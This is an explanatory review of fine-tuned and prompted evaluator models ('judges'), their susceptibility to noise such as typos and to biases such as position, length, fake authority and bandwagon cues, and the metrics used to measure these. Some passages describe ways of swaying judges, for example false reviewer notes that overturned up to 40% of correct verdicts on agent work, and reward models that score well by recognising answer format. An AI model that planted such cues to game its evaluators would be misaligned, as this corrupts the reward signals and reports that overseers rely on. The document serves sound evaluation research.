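# Trade-offs between noise robustness and other biases in fine-tuned evaluator models

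## Fine-tuned evaluators, noise, bias and what counts as a trade-off

A judge, or evaluator, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Researchers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of the quality of an open-ended reply. Judges' verdicts rank competing models and provide the reward signal for training new ones, so a fault in a judge can pass into the models trained on its verdicts.

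Some of these faults are inconsistencies, such as a verdict that changes because of a few typos. Others are systematic biases, such as favouring whichever answer is longer or comes first. Many developers train a model specifically for judging, partly in the hope of removing both kinds of fault. Whether training can remove one fault without making another worse is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because people use "trade-off" to mean several different things.

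### What a judge takes in and puts out

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, define a judge as a function J(I, R, C) → s, where I is the instruction given to the answering model, R is the set of candidate responses, C is the surrounding context (such as a remark about which response most people like) and s is the result. If R contains one response, s is usually a score, such as 7 out of 10. If R contains two, s is usually a choice between them, sometimes with ties allowed. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, also describe judges that rank longer lists, but most work on fine-tuned judges concerns pairs.

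A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that works from instructions alone. A fine-tuned judge has had further training on judgments or preferences, which changes its weights. Judges also differ in their output. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A discriminative judge, better known as a reward model, outputs a single number for each response, and the user compares the numbers. Because it scores each response separately, the order of two responses cannot affect their scores.

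Both kinds learn from preference data, in which each record holds an instruction, two responses and a label for the better one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of using the labels to train generative judges. In supervised fine-tuning, a "teacher" model writes judgments of each pair, the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the label, and the judge learns to reproduce them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the teacher's wrong judgments, training the judge to make a right judgment more probable relative to a wrong one of the same pair. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments, without a teacher, and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label.

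A discriminative judge usually learns by minimizing −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is its score for the preferred response, s₂ is its score for the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as s₁ − s₂ increases.

The label in such a record shows which response won but not why. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that human voters in one widely used collection chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. On data like that, always picking the longer response matches most of the labels, whether or not length influenced the voters.

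### Why developers fine-tune

The early case for fine-tuning was largely practical. In 2023 the usual judge was GPT-4, which researchers could use only through its provider's interface. They had to send their data to the provider, which could change the model at any time. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4's judgments on 100,000 tasks. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, and anyone with the weights could keep running the same version privately. To reduce position bias, they also trained the models on pairs in reversed order, with GPT-4's scores swapped to match, so that an answer's position would not predict whether it won.

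Two years later, Singh and colleagues described fine-tuned judges as often the preferred option because they perform better at a smaller size and resist common biases. The claim about bias is doubtful, because in tests by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuned generative judges tended to be more affected by biasing cues than general-purpose models were. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also warn that fine-tuned judges often overfit their training data, and Singh and colleagues measured drops in accuracy on unfamiliar questions and on responses from newer, stronger models.

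### Noise, bias and error on one example

An example adapted from Zhou and colleagues shows three distinct ways a judge can go wrong. The judge must choose between two answers to the question "Is 0.9 greater than 0.11?"

| Version | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes. 0.9 is greater than 0.11. | No. 0.11 is greater than 0.9. |
| Typos | Yes. 0.9 is graeter tahn 0.11. | No. 0.11 is greter thna 0.9. |
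| Fake citation | Yes. 0.9 is greater than 0.11. | No. See *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, Vol. 4: 0.11 is greater than 0.9. |

Suppose the judge picks the correct answer on the clean text. The typos help neither answer. They are surface noise, a change that keeps the text's meaning and isn't designed to favour either verdict. The invented book gives no reason to believe the wrong answer. If the judge now switches to that answer, and does the same across many questions, it shows judgment bias, a systematic shift in verdicts caused by a feature irrelevant to quality. A judge that picks the wrong answer on the clean text, perhaps because 11 is larger than 9, commits a judgment error, which comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning rather than from an irrelevant feature.

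In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, an ideal verdict depends only on Q, the task-related quality of the responses. A judge is biased if irrelevant attributes or context change its verdict while Q stays fixed, and it makes an error if it misestimates Q. Older papers often mix the two. For example, Zhu and colleagues used "knowledge bias" to describe wrong verdicts that occur because the judge lacks the relevant facts, which is error under this definition.

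Researchers' tests may not fit these definitions exactly. Noise has to preserve meaning, for example, but whether a change does so depends on the text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate noise by rule, and one rule deletes punctuation at random. This does little harm in ordinary prose, but in the decimal example it can turn 0.9 into 09 and 0.11 into 011, which makes the wrong answer right. Ryu and colleagues worked with prose, but they acknowledge that they did not check the meaning of each altered passage.

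An alteration can also be designed as noise and still unintentionally shift judgments mostly in one direction. The judges in that experiment were asked a stereotype-laden question about two people and had to decide which of them, if either, the passage singled out as the answer. Noise changed "neither" to one of the two people far more often than it changed a choice of person to "neither".

Some verdicts change when a judge is run again on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that this happens to 0.13–0.24% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If typos appeared to flip 6% of verdicts, that would be a real effect in the Haiku judge but could be run-to-run variation in the Sonnet one.

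Finally, whether a feature such as length is irrelevant depends on the case. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built some pairs in which the longer answer was padded, so that the right verdict was a tie, and others in which the shorter answer was cut off. Three of five prompted judges leaned toward the padded answers, and all five correctly chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88–100% of cases. Training a judge simply to distrust length would reduce its preference for padding but could make it worse at rejecting truncated answers.

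### Staying put and moving when it matters

Most noise and bias tests count an unchanged verdict as a success, so a useless judge can score well. A judge that always answers "A" gives the same verdict when typos or fake citations are added, but also when the better answer becomes the worse one. It gets a perfect score for noise robustness and the worst possible score for position bias, because it always picks the response in the first slot.

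An earlier version of the JudgeSense benchmark placed the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always chose "A" would score the same as a flawless one. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that they withdrew that version after review and rebuilt the benchmark.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, close the loophole by giving each judge two scores. J(x) is the judge's verdict on an item x, and J(Tx) is its verdict after an edit T. Invariance, S, is the probability that J(Tx) = J(x) when the edit should make no difference. Sensitivity, R, is the probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible in principle,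 so R can't be inferred from a high S.

They then measured both on scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning they held steady under almost all the harmless edits but missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. The harmful edits were small (a dropped hedge, a wider population), and cruder edits might be easier to catch.

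The distinction matters for training because some methods teach invariance directly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from pairs labelled as ties. One way to make such a pair is to take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question, so that neither deserves to win, whatever its style. A lower flip rate (the share of verdicts that change when the input is altered) after such training is an improvement only if the judge still responds to differences that should affect the verdict.

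### Three claims under one word

Researchers studied irrelevant distraction alongside other biases almost from the start. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias, mostly toward the first answer, but reached no firm conclusion on whether judges favour their own answers. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 prompted judges on CoBBLEr, a set of six bias tests. Four concerned order, recognizable model names, self-preference and length. The "bandwagon" test added a fake statistic, such as a claim that 85% of people preferred one system. The distraction test added an irrelevant remark about one system's fondness for oranges and apples. Because the remark named one of the two competing systems, it was closer to a biasing cue than typos are.

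ChatGPT followed the distraction in only 6% of comparisons and the fake majority in 86%, where random choice would have given 25% on each. The balance of biases has shifted since then (Soumik found almost no position bias in five more recent judges, and a strong preference for markdown formatting in four of them), but lopsided results of this sort remain common. They invite talk of a trade-off, which can mean any of three things:

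1. Unevenness: a judge is strong on one test and weak on another.
2. Exchange: an intervention improved a judge on one test and worsened it on the other.
3. Incompatibility: the two kinds of robustness cannot improve together.

Unevenness is the easiest to show because it takes only one judge, two tests and a baseline for each. It does not establish a cause, and the CoBBLEr results are a reason not to infer one quickly. GPT-4 scored zero on both distraction and bandwagon, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model, followed the distraction in 78% of comparisons and the majority opinion in 81%.

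Comparing two different judges also gives only weak evidence of a trade-off. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges with harmless edits and with deliberate damage. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict after 2.4–2.8% of harmless edits and detected 47–53% of the damage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict after about 12% of harmless edits and detected 65–69% of the damage. These results suggest a trade-off, but on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was better on both measures. The two models also differ in size, training data and much else, and neither was derived from the other.

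Showing that an intervention improves one measure while worsening another requires testing the same model on the same items before and after the intervention. Gu and colleagues made such a comparison by changing the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its verdicts, its accuracy on items designed to expose length bias rose from 20.6% to 35.3%, but the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped fell from 68.8% to 49.0%. The fall was measured on 2,633 items and the rise on only 34, so the rise amounts to five more correct answers.

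The baseline for a fine-tuned judge is the model before corrective training. A good experiment would also include a copy that received the same amount of training without the correction. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the correction an effect that any further training would have had. Direct tests of this kind that measure both noise and bias in the same fine-tuned judge are scarce. Much of the available evidence concerns trade-offs between one bias and another, or between bias resistance and general accuracy.

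Incompatibility is a far stronger claim, and a single case of one measure improving while another worsens can't establish it. It needs an argument that both can't improve together, or at least a serious search that finds no exceptions. The experiment by Gu and colleagues includes an exception. When they took the majority verdict of five runs instead of asking for explanations, correct answers on the length test rose from seven to nine, and consistency under swapping rose to 70.1%. Both gains are small, and the first could easily be due to chance.

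The demands for noise robustness and for freedom from other biases do not contradict each other, since a judge whose verdict depended only on Q would pass every valid test of both. Any real obstacle must come from something more specific, such as the capacity of a small model or the contents of a particular training set. Chen and colleagues describe a limited obstacle of this sort for invariance and sensitivity. If a judge gives graded scores and its user decides how large a difference counts as a change of verdict, moving that threshold can increase one while reducing the other. This confines the judge to a trade-off curve, but a different judge may do better on both.

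## Measuring robustness to noise

To measure a judge's robustness to noise, researchers record its verdict on a clean text, damage the text in ways that should not change its meaning, and count how often the verdict changes. Ryu and colleagues published a detailed test of this kind in September 2026 and also counted which way the verdicts changed.

### FABLE, step by step

Their benchmark, FABLE, begins with 42 short scenarios that invite a stereotype about age, religion, disability or one of four other categories. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. Ryu and colleagues filled each scenario with all 91 possible pairs of 14 names, which gives 42 × 91 = 3,822 items. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote an answer to each. The judge reads this answer and decides whether it supports the first person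 (option A), the second (option B) or neither.

They used Llama's answers because about half were neutral and the rest were split evenly between the two people. GPT picked a person in 98% of its answers, which would have left very few neutral verdicts for noise to change.

A program then adds noise of five types. An intensity parameter, p, sets the chance that a rule acts on a given word or punctuation mark. The experiment covers five values of p from 0.1 to 1, and its designers regard 0.3 as closest to what people really write, since roughly a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling. The same p does more damage under some rules than under others:

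| Noise | What the rule does | Words altered at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Removes punctuation marks and capital letters | 16% |
| Informal | Shortens words ("because" to "bc"), stretches vowels ("noonnn"), adds fillers such as "lol" | 25% |
| Typos | Hits a neighbouring key, swaps two letters or drops one | 27% |
| Colloquial | As informal, but with particles such as "lah" or "yaar" instead of fillers | 29% |
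| Combined | Applies informal, typos and punctuation in turn | 47% |

If xᵢ is a clean answer, x̃ᵢ its noisy version and N the number of items, the flip rate is

F = (1/N) Σ 1[J(x̃ᵢ) ≠ J(xᵢ)],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The comparison is with the judge's own clean verdict (the "self-baseline"), not with an answer key. This matters because the judges disagreed even on clean text. Llama chose option B in 29.7% of cases and option A in 15.1%, while Gemma leaned slightly toward A. With a shared key, those differences would have looked like effects of noise. Every change counts, including changes to verdicts that were wrong to begin with, whereas the Bias Sensitivity Rate common in bias tests starts only from correct ones.

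Four judges took the test. At p = 0.3 the results were as follows, with the last two columns giving numbers of verdicts under typos:

| Judge | Flip rate, typos | Flip rate, combined | Neutral to a person | A person to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |

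Llama was about nine times as fragile as Gemma. Typos turned 240 of its neutral verdicts into verdicts against a person, which Ryu and colleagues call fabricated bias, but turned only two verdicts against a person into neutral ones. GPT-5.4 had 30 changes toward fabricated bias and 24 in the other direction, a split statistically indistinguishable from even.

Llama's result held across almost all of the 42 scenarios that the 3,822 items come from, so a few odd scenarios can't explain it. Under combined noise, fabricated verdicts outnumbered erased ones in 41 scenarios and equalled them in the other. Three further runs with different random noise each gave between 253 and 288 fabricated verdicts and at most four erased ones.

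### Errors that point one way

Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise shifts verdicts away from neutral because a neutral verdict requires the judge to take in the whole answer, while a surviving fragment is enough to pick a person. That is plausible, but Llama's flips also suggest a preference for option B. Under combined noise, 471 of its verdicts changed, and 393 of those ended at B (258 from neutral and 135 from option A). Llama already favoured B on clean text, so noise seems to have strengthened an existing preference. This may be position bias, since B always comes second in the prompt, but nobody swapped the names to find out.

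Noise can bias an evaluator's results. Someone using Llama to estimate how often a model stereotypes people would get a higher estimate from badly typed text, and couldn't tell from a flip rate of 10.7% which way the noise had shifted the estimate.

The comparison between judges is more encouraging, as those that flipped less also fabricated less bias. This is partly because a judge that rarely changes its verdict can't fabricate many, but the ratio of fabricated to erased verdicts was also lower among them, at 5.6 to 1 for Qwen3, 3.4 to 1 for Gemma and 1.3 to 1 for GPT-5.4, compared with 120 to 1 for Llama. Gemma is a partial exception, since it flipped less often than GPT-5.4 but had a higher ratio. Erased verdicts outnumbered fabricated ones in only eight of the 100 combinations of judge, noise type and intensity, and never significantly.

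This counts against a universal trade-off, but it does not rule out one caused by a particular training method. The four judges are unrelated models, all prompted rather than fine-tuned, and the only bias considered is the one the noise produced.

The test also measures stability, not correctness. The judge's verdict on the clean passage may be wrong, in which case a flip could be an improvement. Ryu and colleagues think it unlikely that noise exposed a slant the judge had missed, because their rules add no content words and flips became more common as the noise increased. But nobody checked the meaning of the noisy passages. The noise also altered names (at full intensity "Debra Reeves" became "Derba Reevea"), so some flips may reflect trouble matching a misspelt name to an option rather than a judgment about stereotypes.

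### Ruling out chance and changed meaning

Run-to-run variation can cause flips too. FABLE's three open models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so their flips should come from the noise. The study reports no such setting for GPT-5.4, and with a flip rate as low as 1.7%, chance could account for a good part of the flips.

The remedy is to send the clean text twice. In Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, CR is the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition and RR is the share that survive the alteration. The "excess" is

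E = CR − RR.

If 97% of verdicts stay the same when the evaluation is repeated and 91% stay the same when typos are added, the typos account for 6 of the 9 percentage points of changed verdicts. This estimate may be slightly too low, because a chance change sometimes cancels a change caused by the typos.

A judge that answers consistently when a question is repeated can still be biased. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which are judges that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. At least five are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The eight models answered repeated questions more consistently than general-purpose judges of 2026, but they were also more biased.

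Subtraction is also misleading when a judge is very erratic. Bellibatlu and colleagues, who apply it to reworded instructions, point out that if a judge seldom agrees with itself, rewording can't lower its agreement much further and so looks harmless. In one comparison, the same judge appeared less sensitive to wording inside an agent framework than through a direct connection because its agreement with itself had collapsed faster. They therefore draw no conclusions about a judge that agrees with itself on less than 90% of repetitions.

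Checking whether an edit preserves meaning requires human annotators. When Chen and colleagues had three annotators examine edits that were supposed to be harmless, the annotators agreed at least 97% of the time about changes of format, register and word order. Agreement was only 69% for padding and 40% for added elaboration, and both had to be dropped. Some of the padding added claims that the evidence may not support, such as "as is well known".

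Adding noise to answers can make a good evaluator look less robust than it is. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a model on student answers to which a program had added typos, scanning errors, stray words or synonyms. Synonyms reduced its accuracy the most. But the model rejected some of those answers because the new word had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, and a teacher might have rejected them too.

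### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that never changes its verdict passes any noise test. Suppose the answer in a FABLE-style item is "Nothing here tells us who lacked the stamina." The researchers make one copy with typos and another that says Debra Reeves lacked it. A judge that gives all three versions the same verdict passes the typo test but misses the change in meaning.

| Judge | Clean | Typos | Rewritten to blame Debra Reeves |
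|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer | Neither | Neither | Debra Reeves |
| Always says "neither" | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Both judges have a flip rate of zero under typos. Only the last column shows that the second judge ignores the content, which is an extreme case of what theorists call excessive invariance.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that includes edits that should reverse a judge's verdict and edits that should not. For the first kind, called a "label flip" test, a language model rewrites a response so that it breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure. Edits of the second kind change only the layout, paraphrase the response, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. A second model checks the edits, and a person can accept, correct or reject them.

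The trial used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as prompted judges. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on unsafe content for FORTRESS and HarmBench, and marks from 1 to 6 on school essays for Persuade. The table gives the average share of verdicts that were as expected. Layout is shown as a range because there were three layout tests.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
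|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |
| None (identical copies) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |

On FORTRESS, the judges were fairly dependable when only the layout of the responses changed. When responses were rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict, the judges gave that verdict for only half of them.

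The judges did no better on identical copies of the Persuade essays than on copies with blank lines and extra spaces, so the Persuade column is not evidence that these layout changes confuse them. Dev and colleagues score a judge against the expected mark rather than its own verdict on the clean essay, so a judge that disagrees with the benchmark about an essay fails the layout test even if the layout did not affect its verdict. FABLE's self-baseline avoids this problem but does not measure correctness, so a tester who wants to know about both robustness and correctness has to report both scores.

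Dev and colleagues also infer that typos are more likely than changes of meaning to disrupt judges, but their tests contained no typos. Each test had about ten items, so a single item changes a judge's score by about ten points, and small differences in the table mean little.

Edits in opposite directions can also show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. On AgentHarm, which contains records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 93.75% of the records edited to satisfy the rules and 68.75% of those edited to break them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% and 87.5%. There were only 16 records of each kind, but Claude was too lenient and Gemini too strict, which the average of the two scores, 81.25% for both judges, doesn't show.

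### A model borrowed from school testing

Flip rates suit verdicts such as A, B or neither. When a judge gives scores, the size of a change matters too, and some of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separate these differences from noise with a method that examiners use to tell a student's ability from the properties of the questions. They treat the hidden quality of a response as the student's ability and each version of the judge's prompt as a question.

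There are four versions: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three added line breaks, and one that paraphrases five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. These edits alter the judge's instructions and leave the judged text alone, so the test concerns a different weakness from FABLE's. For version p and response j, the probability of a mark of at least k is

P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k | θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))).

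This is the graded response model. θⱼ is the hidden quality of the response and is the same for every version of the prompt. βₚₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a mark of k or more. αₚ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes responses on either side of that point. If typos in the prompt change the marks, this should therefore show up in α and β, not in θ.

Choi and colleagues then apply two criteria. For prompt consistency, they group the responses by the mark they received, measure how much θ varies within each group, and average the results to get one number, V̄ₚ, for each version. The coefficient of variation, C_V, is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by their mean, and it should be below 0.10. The second criterion, marginal reliability, is

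ρ = Var(θ̂ⱼ) / (Var(θ̂ⱼ) + E[σⱼ²]),

where θ̂ⱼ is the estimated quality and σⱼ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. It should exceed 0.7, meaning that at least 70% of the variation reflects differences between responses and not estimation error. Both cut-offs are conventions from other fields.

None of the seven prompted judges met both criteria on all 20 rating tasks. GPT-4o did well at rating the relevance of summaries (C_V = 0.05, ρ = 0.92) but was inconsistent about their coherence (C_V = 0.29). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a C_V of at least 1.00 on every image task, although its ρ on those tasks was above 0.9.

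Qwen3-30B showed the opposite combination when it rated whether lines of dialogue were understandable, with an excellent C_V of 0.03 and a ρ of only 0.53. Its ratings hardly changed when the prompt did, but they carried little information about the dialogue. All seven judges had a low ρ on this task, which may be partly because the scale was yes-or-no.

Choi and colleagues report that larger models are more consistent on text, but not all of their figures fit this. Qwen3-235B did better than the smaller Qwen3 model at rating the relevance of summaries (0.09 against 0.17), but far worse at rating the coherence of assistant replies (0.78 against 0.21).

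C_V also cannot detect a uniform shift in marks, which matters for bias. Suppose typos in the prompt make a judge deduct exactly one mark from every response, turning 5s into 4s and 4s into 3s. The groups still contain the same responses, so the variation within them is the same and C_V is zero, even though every mark has changed. The shift would appear in the β values but not in the main criterion. The method also does not yet model position or verbosity bias, and it applies only to marks, not to choices between two responses.

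### Noise and fine-tuned reward models

The closest match to these tests for fine-tuned judges is *reWordBench*, in which Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some transformations were ordinary noise, such as a wrong letter in 30% of words. Others were closer to biasing cues, such as a comment reading "bad" after each line of the correct program. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell and found that ten leading reward models were all brittle. The most accurate of the seven that output a score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

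They then tried to train the weakness away. An ordinary reward model learns to match a human score s for response y to prompt x. Theirs also had to give similar scores to y and a paraphrase ỹ, by minimizing

(RM(x, y) − s)² + λ(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²,

where RM is the model's score and λ sets the weight of the second demand. On ordinary chat, accuracy on altered text rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. A comparison model that saw the same paraphrases as extra examples, without the added penalty, came out between the two, at 80.8% and 93.0%. The benefit also extended to transformations that were absent from training.

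The before-and-after comparison shows that the model lost accuracy on the clean benchmark and gained robustness to noise, but it does not show whether the model became more or less susceptible to length, authority or other biases. The lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model's judgment got worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that high scores on the clean benchmark partly reflect overfitting. In the benchmark's mathematics section, the right answer always appears in one format and the wrong answer in another, so a model can score well by recognizing the format.

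On the safety questions, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on clean text and from 75.3% to 73.1% on altered text. Because accuracy fell more on clean text, the drop caused by the transformations shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, which makes the model look more robust even though it was less accurate on both kinds of text.

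## Measuring susceptibility to bias, category by category

A bias test works much like a noise test, except that the alteration favours one side and the researchers usually have an answer key, so they can count only the judgments that change from right to wrong. The result is a bias profile with one score for each type of bias. Noise can raise or lower a bias score enough to make a judge look less biased when it has become more biased, but people tend to read the scores as if noise didn't affect them.

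### How JudgeBiasBench makes a biased pair

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of response pairs in which people marked the better response. They drew 500 pairs for each of 12 biases. For every bias except length, they used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not do the work of another cue. They then added the cue in one of four ways:

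| Group | Bias types | How the cue gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness (figures and technical terms) | A language model rewrites both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and removing or weakening it in the better one |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse response, or the words "wait, wait, wait" appear just before it, as if it were a second thought |
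| Presentation | Position | The worse response moves from second place to first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better response opens with a remark such as "I am a woman" |

Rewriting a response to add a cue can also change its quality. In one pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you" and the better response offered a civil debate. The rewriter was supposed to make the worse response only look attractive, but it produced a well-organized and useful guide to arguing, which was the better answer. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge every pair that contained rewritten text or an identity remark, and kept only those where its verdict matched the human label.

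Two PhD students then checked 100 of the surviving rewritten pairs. The cue was present in 95, and the originally better response was still better in 97. A missing cue makes a judge look less biased than it is. If the rewrite reverses which response is better, the judge looks more biased than it is, because even a perfect judge should change its verdict. This happened in two of the 16 beauty pairs, so part of any beauty score may reflect correct judgments.

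The filter also made some of the test sets easier. It removed 1,120 of the 3,500 rewritten pairs, as intended, but it removed 376 of the 1,000 pairs with an identity remark too, even though such a remark can hardly change which response is better. Presumably, Gemini's choice on most of those pairs either differed from the human label before the remark was added or changed because of the remark. The remaining pairs therefore tend to have a clearer winner, and they exclude cases in which the cue led Gemini to choose the worse response.

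The bandwagon, reflection and position sets had no such filter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human label on 94.8% of the unaltered pairs in the gender set but only 74.0% in the bandwagon set. A cue can change the verdict on a close pair more easily than on a clear one, so a higher score for bandwagon than for gender doesn't necessarily mean that majority opinion sways the judge more than identity does.

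### The Bias Sensitivity Rate

Let yᵢ be the human label for pair i, ŷᵢ the judge's verdict on the clean pair and ŷᵢ′ its verdict after the cue. The Bias Sensitivity Rate is

BSR = Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ and ŷᵢ′ ≠ yᵢ] / Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ].

Susceptibility to bias is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Zhou and colleagues exclude verdicts that were wrong from the start to try to keep judgment errors out of the measure.

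Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 4,504 pairs across the 12 types and got 3,777 right on the clean text. The cues turned 384 of those verdicts wrong, which gives a BSR of 384/3,777, or 10.2%. A different sample of pairs would have given a slightly different figure, and the Wilson interval estimates how different:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of originally correct verdicts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.102 and n = 3,777, the interval runs from 9.3% to 11.2%.

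McNemar's test also uses the verdicts that changed from wrong to right, of which Claude had 291. If the cues had left its accuracy unchanged, the two kinds of change should have been about equally common. The test statistic is

(|384 − 291| − 1)² / (384 + 291) = 12.5,

and a value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. The fall in accuracy was therefore probably real, but it was small. Claude lost 93 correct verdicts on balance, which took it from 83.9% to 81.8%.

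BSR is harder to compare before and after fine-tuning because it scores each judge only on the pairs it got right before the cue was added. JudgeLM-7B was right on 53.4% of clean pairs, and guessing would give about 50%, so many of its correct verdicts may be luck, and a small change to the text could easily reverse them. Fine-tuning changes which pairs a judge gets right, so its BSR can rise or fall partly because the pairs are different. Researchers can reduce this problem by also reporting BSR on the pairs that both versions of the judge got right before the cue was added.

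### Scoring without an answer key

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a framework that also covers 12 biases, though its list differs somewhat from JudgeBiasBench's. For most of them it reports a robustness rate, which is one minus the flip rate. This rate needs no human labels, so it is easy to compute and avoids disputes about which answer is better. But like the flip rate, it counts a corrected mistake against the judge. In the JudgeBiasBench results, 675 of Claude's 4,504 verdicts changed, so its robustness rate would be 85.0%, even though 291 of those changes were improvements.

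Unlike BSR, CALM has the safeguard of a consistency rate, measured by a repeat run on the unaltered pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 91.4% of its verdicts when the prompt gave one answer's author an identity such as "refugee" or "Muslim", but it kept only 91.5% when nothing had changed, so the 8.6% of verdicts that changed can't be attributed to the identity. ChatGPT kept 90.6% of its verdicts without fake references and 66.2% with them, so the references had a large effect.

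The consistency rate also shows that CALM's categories are not equally difficult. The verbosity and sentiment tests use mathematics and science questions for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote one good answer and one weaker one. The six judges repeated 97.0–99.9% of their verdicts on those pairs. The authority and bandwagon tests use pairs from preference collections, where the answers are often closer in quality, and consistency there was 85.6–92.5%. Ye and colleagues found stronger bias on the preference pairs and suggest this is because the answers differ less in quality. A judge that seems to resist verbosity bias better than authority bias may therefore just have had an easier verbosity test.

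Cues within a category can also differ greatly in strength. ChatGPT kept 70.0% of its verdicts when the fake reference was a web address and 62.8% when it was a book. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code and inspect files before deciding whether an AI agent completed a task. They added a false note saying that a reviewer had already found the agent's work incomplete. A note citing a confident domain expert overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, while a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. Two benchmarks can therefore report very different authority scores for the same judge.

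### How noise gets into a bias score

A simple model shows how much noise can distort BSR. It is an illustration and not an estimate for any real judge. Suppose that any edit, whatever it contains, makes the judge decide a fraction r of the pairs afresh by tossing a coin. Among the other pairs, the cue overturns a fraction b of the correct verdicts. Half of the coin tosses turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, so

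BSR = r/2 + (1 − r)b.

Now suppose a developer fine-tunes a judge and makes it much steadier but more biased:

| Version | Noise, r | Bias, b | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 22.0% |
| After training | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.03 + 0.94 × 0.18 = 19.9% |

The score improves even though the bias nearly doubles, so a reader relying on BSR alone would mistake this for progress on bias. A before-and-after experiment should detect this kind of trade-off between noise robustness and bias resistance. BSR can also make an unbiased judge look biased. A judge with no bias and r = 0.20 has a BSR of 10%, almost the same as Claude's.

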